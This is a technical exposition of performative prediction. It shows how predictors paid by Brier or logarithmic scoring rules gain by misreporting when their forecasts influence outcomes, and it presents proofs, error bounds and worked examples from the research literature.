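The best report is therefore on the same side of one half as the fixed point, but at a different distance. For α = 0.25, it is 1.5 times as far from one half, so the best report is 0.65 when the fixed point is 0.6, and 0.95 when the fixed point is 0.8. For α = −0.5, it is only 0.75 times as far, so the best report is 0.575 when the fixed point is 0.6.

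Whether α is positive or negative, the probability of the event moves away from one half. Its displacement from the fixed point is

f(p) − p* = α²(p* − 1/2)/(1 − 2α),

and squaring α removes its sign. A predictor that can influence the event in either direction uses whichever misreport makes the event more predictable.

As α approaches 1/2, the denominator approaches zero and the best report moves quickly towards certainty. With p* = 0.6, the best report is 0.65 at α = 0.25. At α = 0.4 it is 0.8, although the true probability is then only 0.68, and at α = 4/9 it reaches 1. Beyond that, the formula gives a value above 1, so the predictor reports 1. The same happens at weaker influence if the fixed point is further from one half. With p* = 0.9 and α = 0.25, for example, the formula gives 1.1, so the predictor again reports 1. The true probability is then 0.925, and the expected score is −0.075,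 compared with −0.09 for an honest report of 0.9.

Once α reaches 1/2, moving the report farther from one half raises the outcome value at least as fast as it raises the penalty. The predictor then reports 1 whenever p* is above one half and 0 whenever it is below, however close p* is to one half. With p* = 0.51 and α = 0.5, it reports 1 although the event's probability is only 0.755.

The logarithmic rule has no such simple formula, but solving the general condition numerically gives a similar answer near the middle of the range. With p* = 0.6 and α = 0.25, the best report is about 0.646, compared with 0.65 under the Brier rule. The two rules differ more at the extremes. Under the logarithmic rule, a predictor never reports 1 unless the event is certain, because doing so would risk an infinite penalty.

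### The bank run

In the bank-run example, an expert paid by the Brier rule does best by reporting 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues do not score the possible reports, but the scores below come from applying the Brier formula to their response function, rounded where necessary.

| Printed probability | Actual probability | Outcome value | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
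| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 0.031 | 0.082 | −0.0754 | 0.0026 | −0.0780 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.0511 | 0.0029 | −0.0540 |

The expert's expected score keeps rising as the reported probability increases from the fixed point at 0.9 to 1. The general condition doesn't hold at 1, where the actual error is 0.054 and the right-hand side of the condition is 0.265 × 1/2, or about 0.13. The expert would exaggerate even more if probabilities could exceed 1.

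Near the fixed point at 10%, the expert can raise the expected score by printing a lower figure. The condition holds at a report of about 3.1%, where the actual chance of a run is about 8.2%. This report scores higher than any other in the lower part of the range and higher than all three fixed points, but lower than printing 100%. The condition also holds at about 51.6%, which has the lowest expected score of any report, roughly −0.25.

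If the newspaper paid its expert by the logarithmic rule, the expert would maximize expected pay by reporting about 97.3%, and printing that figure would make the probability of a run about 93.7%. The expert wouldn't report 100%, because the penalty would be infinite if no run happened, but would still gain by making a run more likely and overstating its probability.

### More than two outcomes

With more outcomes, matrices take the place of the derivatives f′ and g′. Let J_f be the matrix that shows how each outcome's probability responds to each reported probability, and let J_g be the matrix of curvatures. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gradient of the expected score is

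∇S(p, f(p)) = J_g(p)ᵀ(f(p) − p) + J_f(p)ᵀg(p),

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. Because probabilities always sum to 1, only changes that sum to zero are possible, and they accordingly adjust g so that its entries sum to zero. At an optimal report that gives every outcome a positive probability, the gradient is zero, so

J_g(p)ᵀ(p − f(p)) = J_f(p)ᵀg(p).

This is the two-outcome condition with both sides multiplied by the curvature. The transposed J_f also shows that, with more than two outcomes, a predictor may misreport the probabilities of some outcomes to change the probability of another.

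Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are running in an election. If the forecast gives A and B equal chances, their actual chances of winning are 26% each and C's is 48%. For every percentage point by which the forecast puts A ahead of B, the actual chances of A and B each fall by 0.1 points and C's rise by 0.2 points. The only self-consistent forecast is (0.26, 0.26, 0.48). The Brier rule for multiple outcomes gives a score of 2pᵢ − ‖p‖² when outcome i occurs, where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. Under this rule, the self-consistent forecast has an expected score of 0.3656.

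The best forecast is (0.30, 0.20, 0.50), with an expected score of 0.37. It puts A ten points ahead of B, which changes the actual chances to (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The forecast is exactly right about C but wrong about A and B, whose actual chances are equal. The forecaster misstates those two chances to help C, the favourite, because a stronger favourite makes the election easier to predict.

### When the fixed point is still the best report

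At a fixed point, the error p − f(p) is zero, so the condition allows a fixed point p* strictly between 0 and 1 to be optimal only if f′(p*)·g(p*) = 0. This means that at p*, either the outcome doesn't respond to small changes in the report, or the predictor's score doesn't depend on the outcome.

Under the Brier rule, the slope g is zero at p = 1/2. Suppose the linear model's fixed point is also there. Moving the report a distance d from the fixed point moves the probability by αd. This raises the outcome value by α²d² and adds a misreporting penalty of (1 − α)²d². When α is below 1/2, the penalty is larger, so the predictor reports one half. When α is exactly 1/2, the gain and penalty are equal, and every report has an expected score of −0.25. When α is above 1/2, the honest report of one half has the lowest expected score. At α = 0.6, for instance, it still scores −0.25, while a report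 of 0 or 1 scores −0.2. For small departures, the same threshold applies to any smooth strictly proper rule at a fixed point where g is zero, because the rule's curvature multiplies the gain and the penalty equally.

If instead f is flat at the fixed point, a small change in the report leaves the probability almost unchanged, so the predictor has little to gain from nearby reports. It may still do better with a very different report. Suppose readers ignore any forecast up to 0.9, leaving the probability at 0.6, but react to higher forecasts, so that a report of 1 raises it to 0.95. If f rises in a straight line between reports of 0.9 and 1, the only fixed point is 0.6. Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of −0.24, while reporting 1 gives −0.05.

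Even if f is flat at the fixed point, a nearby report can score better. If f(p) = 0.6 + 10(p − 0.6)² near 0.6, its slope is zero at the fixed point, but it rises steeply on both sides. A report of 0.61 produces a probability of 0.601 and scores slightly more than the fixed point's −0.24.

With more than two outcomes, the corresponding requirement is J_f(p)ᵀg(p) = 0. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that either g is then zero or J_f is singular, in which case some small change in the report has no first-order effect on the outcome, though changes in other directions may. In the election example, suppose the forecast could shift support only between A and B. At the fixed point they are equally likely to win, so moving a little probability from one to the other has no first-order effect on the outcome value. If the influence is weak, the honest forecast still scores best.

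The derivative need not be zero for a report of 0 or 1 to be optimal, because these are the ends of the range. Under the Brier rule, a fixed point at 0 or 1 is optimal, since a correct claim of certainty scores 0, the best possible score. Between the ends, a fixed point is optimal only if f is flat or g is zero there, and a slight change in how people react to the forecast is usually enough to make that condition fail.

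## Proofs that no strictly proper rule escapes

The argument that a small misreport raises the expected score assumes a smooth rule, so it doesn't cover rules whose honest-score function G has kinks. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule, smooth or not, guarantees that a fixed point is the best report. Their Proposition 1 applies to any strictly proper rule and any distribution p* that gives every outcome a positive probability. For each such pair, there is an influence function f with a Lipschitz constant below 1 and p* as its only fixed point, under which some other report has a higher expected score than p*.

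The scoring rule is chosen before f, so the f for which it fails may depend on the rule. Under a constant f, the fixed point still has the best expected score, so the proposition does not claim that the rule fails for every f.

The proposition also does not imply that one f defeats every rule. Under f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, the fixed point is 0.6, but the plain Brier rule leads the predictor to report 0.65. If the principal subtracts 0.2 from the Brier score whenever the event happens, the rule remains strictly proper, but its slope g is now zero at 0.6, and the predictor does best by reporting 0.6. However, to choose this deduction the principal must already know the fixed point, and so has no need to ask for a forecast. The adjusted rule also fails under other influence functions. If the fixed point stays at 0.6 but the influence rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the predictor does best by reporting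 0, although the event then has a probability of 0.06.

Under the Lipschitz condition, f has no jumps, so a self-consistent report exists, and there is only one. A false report therefore cannot be explained by the lack of a self-consistent report or by a choice among several.

### The proof

The proof begins with the case where the influence is exactly 1, so f(p) = p. Every report then equals the outcome's actual probability, and the expected score for reporting p is G(p).

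If two distributions lie equally far from p* in opposite directions, p* is their midpoint. Since G is strictly convex, the average of G at the two distributions is higher than G(p*), so at least one of them, p′, has G(p′) > G(p*). A predictor with an influence of 1 prefers p′ to p*, and reporting p′ would still be honest, because p′ would come true as well.

Now lower the influence to some α slightly below 1, so that f(p) = p* + α(p − p*). This function shrinks every distance by the factor α, which leaves p* as the only fixed point and makes p′ false. If the predictor reports p′, outcomes follow a mixture of p′ and p* with weights α and 1 − α. The expected score is an average over outcomes, so it mixes in the same way:

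S(p′, f(p′)) = αG(p′) + (1 − α)S(p′, p*).

As α approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches G(p′). The honest report scores G(p*) at any level of influence. G(p′) exceeds G(p*) by a fixed amount, so once α is close enough to 1, the false report p′ scores higher than the only honest one.

The formula also shows how close to 1 the influence must be. In terms of the divergence D, the false report wins whenever

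α > D(p′, p*) / (D(p′, p*) + G(p′) − G(p*)).

If the divergence is finite, the right-hand side is below 1 because G(p′) is greater than G(p*). Oesterheld and colleagues keep the divergence finite by choosing a p′ that gives every outcome a positive probability. Under the logarithmic rule, p′ = 1 would not work because its expected penalty would be infinite.

For the Brier rule with p* = 0.5 and p′ = 1, the divergence and the difference in G are both 0.25, which gives the threshold of 1/2 already found for this fixed point. With an influence of 0.9, reporting 1 produces a probability of 0.95 and an expected score of −0.05, compared with −0.25 for the honest report. With an influence of 0.4, reporting 1 has an expected score of −0.3, which is worse than the honest score. For the logarithmic rule with p* = 0.5 and p′ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.58. With an influence of 0.9, reporting 0.9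 has an expected score of about −0.41, compared with −0.69 for the honest report.

These examples use strong influence, but most fixed points lose to another report under much weaker influence. Under the Brier rule with p* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4 for a report p′ of 1, 0.25 for 0.7 and about 0.045 for 0.61. It falls towards zero as p′ approaches p*, consistent with the finding that a small enough misreport raises the expected score under any smooth rule with g(p*) ≠ 0. The proof uses only convexity and continuity, not derivatives, so it also covers fixed points where g is zero and rules whose G has kinks, which this finding leaves out.

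The proof cannot cover every fixed point at which one outcome is certain. Such a distribution is a corner of the simplex, so it is not the midpoint of two other distributions. If G is finite, it reaches its highest value at a corner, and a predictor whose fixed point is that corner cannot get a higher expected score by predicting anything else, whatever f is.

A year earlier, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proved a narrower result for two outcomes, linear influence and rules that treat the outcomes symmetrically. Unless the fixed point p* is 0, 0.5 or 1, some report close to it scores higher. Chan also lets the principal audit the predictor, with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and p*. This brings the report closer to p*, but no finite penalty makes the predictor report exactly p*, because a very small move away from p*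 barely raises the penalty. Under the Brier rule with p* = 0.6 and an influence of 0.25, an expected penalty of 4.5 times the squared distance moves the best report from 0.65 to 0.605.

In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts pull the probability towards one half, as when supporters of a supposedly certain winner stay at home. Chan uses a different standard of honesty here, counting a report as honest if it equals the probability the event had before the forecast. If that probability was 0.8, a report of 0.8 lowers it to 0.692, so the honest report is not self-consistent. The predictor's avoidance of the honest report is therefore only weak evidence about whether it avoids fixed points.

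### Why improper rules do not help

Giving up properness does not help, because no rule that scores one report against one outcome makes the fixed point the only optimal report under every f with a Lipschitz constant below 1. Suppose some rule did. These functions include the constant ones. When f(p) = q for every report p, the only fixed point is q, so the rule would have to satisfy S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q. Since q could be any distribution, the rule would be strictly proper, and by Proposition 1 every strictly proper rule fails under some other f.

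A weaker requirement is that the honest report at least tie for the best score. A constant rule, which gives the same score for every report and outcome, meets this requirement, but Boeken and colleagues exclude such rules from their analysis. With two outcomes, almost no other rule meets it. If G were higher at one report between 0 and 1 than at another, the construction in the proof would again make a false report score higher than the honest one. So G must be flat between 0 and 1, and all reports in that range get the same score whatever happens. The rule can still penalise a claim of certainty that turns out wrong, but it gives no reason to report 0.3 instead of 0.7.

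Chan proposes combining a constant rule with the audit. The predictor receives a fixed salary minus the expected audit penalty, so all of the incentive comes from the audit, and the predictor does best by reporting p*. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and that basing the penalty on the distance from p* implicitly assumes some knowledge of p*.

An improper rule can work if the principal knows the strength of the influence. If f is linear with an influence α between 0 and 1, the principal can add a bonus of αp(1 − p) to the Brier score, whatever the outcome. The bonus is largest for a report of one half, so it offsets what the predictor gains by pushing the probability towards 0 or 1. The expected score becomes a constant minus (1 − α)(p − p*)², which is highest at the fixed point, wherever that lies. With p* = 0.6 and α = 0.25, the honest report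 scores −0.18, and 0.65, the best report without the bonus, scores about −0.182.

The bonus causes errors when the principal is wrong about the influence. If the report has no effect and the event's probability is 0.6, the same bonus leads the predictor to report 0.58. A principal who does not know f cannot tell which situation applies. The argument covers only methods that score one report against one outcome, but Boeken and colleagues prove a separate impossibility theorem for conditional forecasts.

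### How often the honest report is optimal

Proposition 1 shows that every strictly proper rule has at least one f for which an honest report is not optimal, but such functions could be rare. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider a random f. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which, with probability 1, no report that gives every outcome a positive probability is both optimal and a fixed point.

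With two outcomes, the random function is a random curve F. The theorem requires a twice differentiable scoring rule and twice continuously differentiable curves, so that neither the height nor the slope of a curve changes abruptly. It also requires that, at every report p, the height F(p) and the slope F′(p) have a joint probability density that never exceeds some constant C. This spreads out the randomness, so that no particular height, slope or combination of the two has a positive probability.

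The condition for an optimal report implies that a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if g or F′ is zero there. A strictly convex G has at most one point where its slope g is zero, which is 1/2 for the Brier rule. That point is a fixed point only if F(1/2) = 1/2. Since F(1/2) is a random quantity with a density, it equals 1/2 with probability zero.

The case F′(p) = 0 takes more work because it could arise at any p. For each p, the probability that F(p) = p and F′(p) = 0 is zero, but there are uncountably many values of p, so the probability that this happens at some p could still be positive. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of equalling any given value, yet it always equals some value.

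A flat fixed point must satisfy two equations, F(p) = p and F′(p) = 0, with only one unknown, p, so the probability that one exists is zero. To see why, divide the range from 0 to 1 into N pieces of equal width, and consider curves for which F(p) − p and F′(p) both change at a rate of at most K. If a piece contains a flat fixed point, both quantities are within K/(2N) of zero at the middle of that piece. The probability of this is at most CK²/N², because their joint density is at most C. The total over all N pieces is at most CK²/N, which falls to zero as N grows. This holds for every K.

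For ordinary fixed points, which satisfy only F(p) = p, each of the N pieces contributes a probability of order 1/N, so their sum gives a bound that does not shrink as N grows. The bound cannot shrink to zero because a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself always has a fixed point.

With n outcomes, the exceptional case is a singular J_F, where some small change in the report has no first-order effect. The unknowns are now the report, which has n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the direction of the change, which has n − 2, for a total of 2n − 3. The fixed-point condition gives n − 1 equations, and the condition that the change has no first-order effect gives another n − 1, for a total of 2n − 2. With three outcomes, for example, there are three unknowns and four equations. Oesterheld and colleagues complete the argument with a theorem from a 2009 book by Azaïs and Wschebor on random processes.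 The theorem shows that, under these smoothness and density conditions, a system with one more equation than unknowns almost surely has no solution.

The principal must choose the rule before f is drawn. Preparing a thousand rules in advance would not help, because each one fails with probability 1, so almost surely they all fail. The deduction of 0.2 in the earlier example worked because the principal could choose from a continuous range of deductions after learning where the fixed point was.

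### The Gaussian-process example

In their supplement, Oesterheld and colleagues give Gaussian processes as an example of a family of random curves that meets the conditions. In a Gaussian process, the curve's heights at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function sets the average height at each point, and a kernel sets how strongly the heights at different points vary together. If both functions are smooth, the curves are smooth and the height and slope at each point are jointly normal.

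For instance, suppose the curves vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their slopes vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the squared exponential kernel, a common choice, the height and slope at the same point are independent, so their joint density is at most 1/(2π × 0.1 × 0.2), or about 8.

A normal variable can take any value, so some of these curves go below 0 or above 1 and cannot represent probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues discard them by conditioning on the whole curve staying between 0 and 1. This multiplies the density of the remaining curves by at most one over the probability that a curve stays in this range. The bound therefore stays finite if that probability is positive, which they leave for the reader to prove. It is positive in the example above, because a continuous Gaussian process on a closed interval has a positive probability of staying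 within any given distance of its mean. A curve in this example must stray five standard deviations from its mean to leave the range, so few curves are discarded and the bound remains close to 8.

Besides smoothness, the example needs the curve's height and slope both to vary, with neither determining the other. Suppose a single normal variable sets the height of the whole curve, so that every curve is a horizontal line. The mean and kernel are then as smooth as possible, but the slope is always zero, so the height and slope have no joint density. The report has no influence in these environments, and the honest report is optimal in all of them.

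### Where the theorem does not apply

Assuming a density excludes any family in which the influence has a positive probability of being exactly zero. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will read the forecast, and will learn before making it whether anyone will, then the honest report is optimal at least 30% of the time. The theorem does not help to estimate how often real forecasts have no influence. With more than two outcomes, the assumption also excludes environments such as the election in which forecasts shift support only between A and B, because J_F is then singular at every report.

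Smoothness is also a substantial assumption, since people often react to round numbers or thresholds. Suppose readers round a forecast to the nearest 10%, and each ten-point increase in the rounded forecast raises the event's probability by half a percentage point. If the probability is 60% when the forecast rounds to 60%, then a report of 60% is self-consistent. To raise the probability to 60.5%, the predictor would have to report at least 65%. Under the Brier rule, the change in probability would improve the expected score by about 0.001, but the gap between the report and the probability would worsen it by about 0.002, so the self-consistent report is optimal. It remains optimal if all the numbers change slightly, so in a random family of such step functions, a self-consistent report can be optimal with positive probability.

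The theorem also does not cover reports of certainty, which can be both true and optimal. For example, if a trusted forecaster says a concert is certain to be cancelled, the organisers might always cancel it.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the error is not exactly zero. Under the Brier rule, an optimal report of 0.6 is wrong by 0.02 if the slope of f there is 0.2, and by 0.0001 if the slope is 0.001. Neither report is a fixed point, but few users would notice the second error.

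### What was already known about optimal and stable models

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues used a biased coin to show that an optimal model can differ from a stable one. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the model's influence. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). For positive μ, the two values are equal only if ε = 0.

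For coins with X = 1, this is the linear influence model under the Brier rule. With μ = 0.075 and ε = 0.25, the stable prediction is 0.6 and the optimal one is 0.65, as in the running example with the same fixed point and influence. So the gap under the Brier rule was in print three years before Oesterheld and colleagues' general result.

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives an example with a different loss. The model has one parameter θ, the data z have mean a₁θ + a₀, and the loss is zθ, so the expected loss is a₁θ² + a₀θ. With a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1, the optimal parameter is −0.25, with an expected loss of −0.125, while the stable one is −0.5, with an expected loss of 0. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains an example in which the stable point even has the highest expected loss of any choice, at levels of influence where repeated retraining still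 converges to it. The Brier rule behaves in the same way when the fixed point is 1/2 and the influence is between 1/2 and 1.

These examples leave open whether a different loss would close the gap. A loss of θ² does, because the optimal and stable models are then always the same, but it cannot elicit beliefs because it does not depend on the data. Proposition 1 shows that every loss that can elicit beliefs when predictions have no influence on the outcome leaves a gap in some environment. Theorem 2 shows that a gap is the normal case in smooth random environments.

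Researchers in the two literatures also draw opposite conclusions from the gap. Izzo and colleagues regard low loss on the resulting data as the main purpose of training, so they criticise earlier methods for stopping at stable points and introduce an algorithm that converges to the optimal point. For a probability forecast, however, the stable point is the honest report. In the coin example, an algorithm that reaches the optimum moves the prediction from the correct value of 0.6 to an incorrect 0.65.

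## How slope and curvature limit the error

A predictor that influences the outcome will seldom report the exact truth, but the error of its best report is limited. With two outcomes, if the best report p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the condition for an optimal report makes its error f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p). Since |f′(p)| is at most the Lipschitz constant L, the error is at most L|g(p)|/g′(p), where L measures the predictor's influence, |g(p)| its stake in the event, and g′(p) the curvature. In the running example, the error of the best report, 0.65, equals this bound because f has the same slope everywhere.

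The condition leaves out reports of 0 and 1, which are often optimal under the Brier rule. With more outcomes it is also an equation between vectors, which does not directly give the size of the error. Oesterheld and colleagues cover both cases with their Theorem 3. If f, G and g are differentiable at an optimal report p, and the curvature there is positive, then

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖J_f(p)‖ · ‖g(p)‖ / γ(p).

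The left-hand side is the inaccuracy, measured as a Euclidean distance. On the right, ‖J_f(p)‖ is the largest factor by which f stretches a small change in the report at p, so it is at most L. The quantity γ(p) is the curvature of G at p in the direction where G curves least.

### Why the limit holds

The proof compares the optimal report p with reports slightly closer to f(p), the distribution that p produces. Every point on the straight line from p to f(p) is a probability distribution, so the predictor could report it, even if p assigns probability 1 to one outcome. Since p is optimal, a small step along that line cannot raise the expected score.

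Let d = f(p) − p, so that ‖d‖ is the inaccuracy. By the gradient formula for the expected score, a step in the direction d changes the score at the rate

dᵀJ_g(p)d + g(p)ᵀJ_f(p)d.

The first term is the effect of changing the report while the outcome distribution stays the same. A step towards the truth reduces the penalty for misreporting, so this term is positive, and it is at least γ(p)‖d‖². The second term is the effect of the change in the outcome distribution while the report stays the same. It can be negative, but its size is at most ‖g(p)‖ · ‖J_f(p)‖ · ‖d‖. The two terms cannot add up to more than zero, so

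γ(p)‖d‖² ≤ ‖g(p)‖ · ‖J_f(p)‖ · ‖d‖,

and dividing by γ(p)‖d‖ gives the theorem.

In the bank example, an expert paid by the Brier rule publishes a forecast of 100%, although the probability of a run is then 94.6%. Lowering the forecast by one percentage point would raise the expected score by about 0.0011 by reducing the misreport, but it would also make a run less likely, which would lower the expected score by about 0.0027. The error of 0.054 is well below the limit of about 0.13 because the expert cannot publish a forecast above 100%.

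The election example comes closer to its limit. The best forecast gives A five points too many and B five too few, a Euclidean error of about 0.071. The stretching factor is about 0.346, the length of g is about 0.432 and the curvature is 2, so the limit is about 0.075. The error would equal the limit only if the forecast shifted the candidates' chances exactly in the direction of g, but the forecast takes support equally from A and B, and g has different values for the two.

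### The Brier and logarithmic limits

To bound the error before seeing the report, a user needs the largest value of |g|/g′ over all reports. The table gives this ratio for several reports, in units of probability. Multiplying each ratio by L gives the largest possible error at that report.

| Report | Ratio under the Brier rule | Ratio under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
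| 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| 0.824 | 0.324 | 0.224 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.198 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.045 |

Under the Brier rule, the ratio is the distance of the report from one half. A best report of 0.5 is therefore exactly right, and a best report of 0.6 is wrong by at most L/10. The ratio is largest for reports of 0 and 1, so the error is never more than L/2. When the influence L is 0.25, this limit is 12.5 percentage points. A predictor whose fixed point is about 0.833 has an error this large, because it reports 1 when the true probability is 0.875. If the fixed point is higher, the predictor still reports 1, but the error is smaller.

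For the logarithmic rule, the ratio is p(1 − p) · |ln(p/(1 − p))|. Oesterheld and colleagues find numerically that it peaks at a report of about 0.824 or, by symmetry, 0.176. They give the error limit as 0.316L in Euclidean distance, which is about 0.224L in probability. At an influence of 0.25, the largest error is about 5.6 percentage points. It occurs when the fixed point is close to 0.75, where the predictor reports about 0.824 and the true probability is about 0.768.

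The logarithmic and Brier rules limit the error almost equally for reports near one half, but the overall limit is less than half as large under the logarithmic rule. At a report of 0.99, the predictor's stake is about 4.6 under the logarithmic rule and 0.98 under the Brier rule. But the curvature is about 101 under the logarithmic rule and still 2 under the Brier rule, so the logarithmic penalty for misreporting is much larger relative to the stake. As the report approaches 0 or 1, the logarithmic rule's ratio of stake to curvature falls to zero, and its infinite penalty keeps an uncertain predictor from reporting exactly 0 or 1.

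An error that is small in probability can be large in proportion. With an influence of 0.25 and a fixed point of about 0.975, the best report under the logarithmic rule is 0.99 and the true probability is about 0.979. The error is only 1.1 percentage points, but the event is about twice as likely not to happen as the forecast implies. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also measure errors in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and find that these remain high for fixed points near 0 and 1.

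They count bounded errors in log odds as an advantage of the logarithmic rule, since under the Brier rule the error is infinite whenever the predictor wrongly claims certainty. Strictly, the logarithmic rule keeps the error finite but sets no upper limit on it. The error grows very slowly, however. At a report of 0.9999 and an influence of 0.25, the chance that the event will not happen is only 3.3 times the stated one.

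A simpler version of Theorem 3 divides the largest slope anywhere by the smallest curvature anywhere. It gives the same limit of L/2 for the Brier rule, but no limit for the logarithmic rule, because the slope grows without bound near 0 and 1. To limit the error for the logarithmic rule, the ratio has to use the slope and curvature at the same report.

### From inaccuracy to distance from the fixed point

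A report can be close to the truth it creates but far from the fixed point. If L is below 1, however, a limit on the inaccuracy also limits the distance from p*. The path from p to p* can go through f(p), so by the triangle inequality

‖p − p*‖ ≤ ‖p − f(p)‖ + ‖f(p) − p*‖.

Since p* = f(p*), the last term is the distance between f(p) and f(p*), which is at most L‖p − p*‖. Moving this to the left and dividing by 1 − L gives

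‖p − p*‖ ≤ ‖p − f(p)‖ / (1 − L).

This step uses nothing about scoring rules and holds for any report. Combining it with Theorem 3 gives Theorem 4, which limits the distance between an optimal report and the fixed point to

‖p − p*‖ ≤ L‖g(p)‖ / ((1 − L)γ(p)).

In units of probability, the largest possible distance is L/(2(1 − L)) under the Brier rule and about 0.224L/(1 − L) under the logarithmic rule. At an influence of L = 0.25, these are about 0.167 and 0.075. The Brier limit exceeds 1 when L is above 2/3, and the logarithmic limit does when L is above about 0.82. A limit above 1 is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

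In the linear model with a positive α, the distance between the best report and the fixed point is exactly as large as the triangle inequality allows. When α is negative, a higher forecast lowers the true probability, and the report is much closer to the fixed point than Theorem 4 requires. In the traffic example with p* = 0.6 and α = −0.5, the best report is 0.575 and the true probability is 0.6125. For this inaccuracy of 0.0375, Theorem 4 allows a distance of up to 0.075, but the report is only 0.025 from the fixed point. The report and the resulting probability lie on opposite sides of p*, so the gap between them is larger than the distance of either from p*.

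### Nearly accurate reports far from the fixed point

Strong influence can make a forecast more accurate while moving the outcome further. Under the Brier rule with p* = 0.6 and α = 0.8, the predictor reports 1 and the true probability is 0.92. The error of eight percentage points is smaller than the 12.5 points possible at an influence of 0.25. But the report is 0.4 above the fixed point, and the forecast has raised the event's probability from 60% to 92%. A user who checked only whether forecasts matched outcomes would see a modest overstatement and miss the much larger effect on the outcome.

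In the linear model under the Brier rule, the best report is on the same side of one half as the fixed point, so the two are never more than 0.5 apart. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that, for every strictly proper rule, there are influence functions with L below 1 for which the distance is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

For example, let f(p) = 0.99 − 0.995(0.99 − p) for reports up to 0.99, and f(p) = 0.99 for higher reports. The Lipschitz constant is 0.995 and the only fixed point is 0.99. Under the Brier rule, the honest report of 0.99 has an expected score of −0.0099. A report of 0 produces a probability of 0.00495 and has the best available expected score, −0.00495. The predictor therefore scores best by reporting that the event is impossible, which is almost accurate, even though the only fully accurate report is that the event is almost certain. The inaccuracy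 divided by 1 − L is 0.00495/0.005 = 0.99, which equals the distance from the fixed point, so the triangle-inequality step cannot be improved here.

The flat part of f matters in this example. Without it, a report of 1 would make the event almost certain and score even better, so the predictor would stay near the fixed point. Because f never rises above 0.99, the predictor can make the event more predictable only by moving its report to the opposite end of the range.

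The general proof uses the strict convexity of G, which makes honest reports near at least one end of the range score higher than all honest reports in the middle. Suppose that end is 0. Oesterheld and colleagues place the fixed point just below 1, give f a slope slightly below 1 up to that point, and make f flat above it. As the slope approaches 1, a report near 0 becomes almost true, so its expected score approaches the high score of an honest report there. A report that leaves the event with a middling or high probability scores at most as much as an honest report of that probability, which scores less than the report near 0. The best report must therefore be near 0. If honest reports near 1 score higher instead, the mirror image of this construction works.

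### An older limit from performative prediction

Theorem 4 resembles a 2020 result by Perdomo and colleagues, who showed that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and the model's influence is weak. They used the result to argue that repeated retraining, which leads to stable models, also gives nearly minimal loss. For a probability forecast, this closeness means the best-scoring report is nearly honest.

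Their argument carries over to scoring rules in a few lines. Let p be an optimal report and p* a fixed point. If the outcome distribution stayed at p*, reporting p instead of p* would lower the expected score by the divergence D(p, p*). The report actually moves the distribution from p* to f(p), which changes the score by g(p)(f(p) − p*). Since p scores at least as well as p*, this change must make up for the loss:

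D(p, p*) ≤ g(p)(f(p) − p*).

Under the Brier rule, the left-hand side is (p − p*)² and the right-hand side is at most |2p − 1| · L · |p − p*|. The distance |p − p*| is therefore at most L|2p − 1|, which is never more than L.

For the Brier rule, Theorem 4 gives a tighter limit than the older argument when influence is weak. At L = 0.25, it limits the distance to 0.167, while the older argument limits it to 0.25. The two limits are equal at L = 0.5, and the older one is tighter above that. At L = 0.8, the older limit is 0.8, while Theorem 4 gives 2, which is too large to be informative. The older argument also does not require f to be differentiable, and it applies to each fixed point when there are several. In the example with L = 0.995, the distance is 0.99, so the older limit can be improved only slightly near L = 1.

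*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses the same argument for a robust version of the problem, and also limits how much worse the stable point is than the optimal one. For the Brier rule, the corresponding limit on the score an honest predictor gives up is L². This limit can be lowered to L²/4, because a misreport at distance d from p* gains at most Ld − d². At an influence of L = 0.1, an honest predictor gives up at most 0.0025.

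Perdomo and colleagues base their limit on two figures, the largest effect of the data on the loss and the smallest curvature. *Outside the Echo Chamber* warns that the first figure is often so large that the limit is uninformative, and for the logarithmic rule it is infinite. Theorem 4 avoids this problem by comparing slope and curvature at the report, which also lets a designer shrink the limit somewhat by choosing a different rule.

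Perdomo and colleagues instead shrink their limit by regularising the loss, which means adding a term that favours some models regardless of the data. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this for forecasts because a regularised scoring rule is no longer proper. For example, the bonus of αp(1 − p) discussed earlier leads a predictor that cannot influence the outcome to misreport.

### Simulations with two outcomes

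Oesterheld and colleagues tested their theoretical limits on the linear influence model. They varied both the influence α and the fixed point from 0 to 1, and computed the best report for each combination. They measured distances from the fixed point only up to α = 0.95, because the calculation becomes unstable as f approaches the identity function. At each α, they compared the largest error and the largest distance with the limits.

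Under both rules, the limits are tight for α up to 0.5, meaning that for some fixed point the best report is as wrong as the theorem allows. Above 0.5, the largest error falls even though the limit keeps rising. The figures in the table follow from the conditions for the best report and are in units of probability.

| Influence α | Largest Brier error | Brier limit | Largest logarithmic error | Logarithmic limit |
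|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
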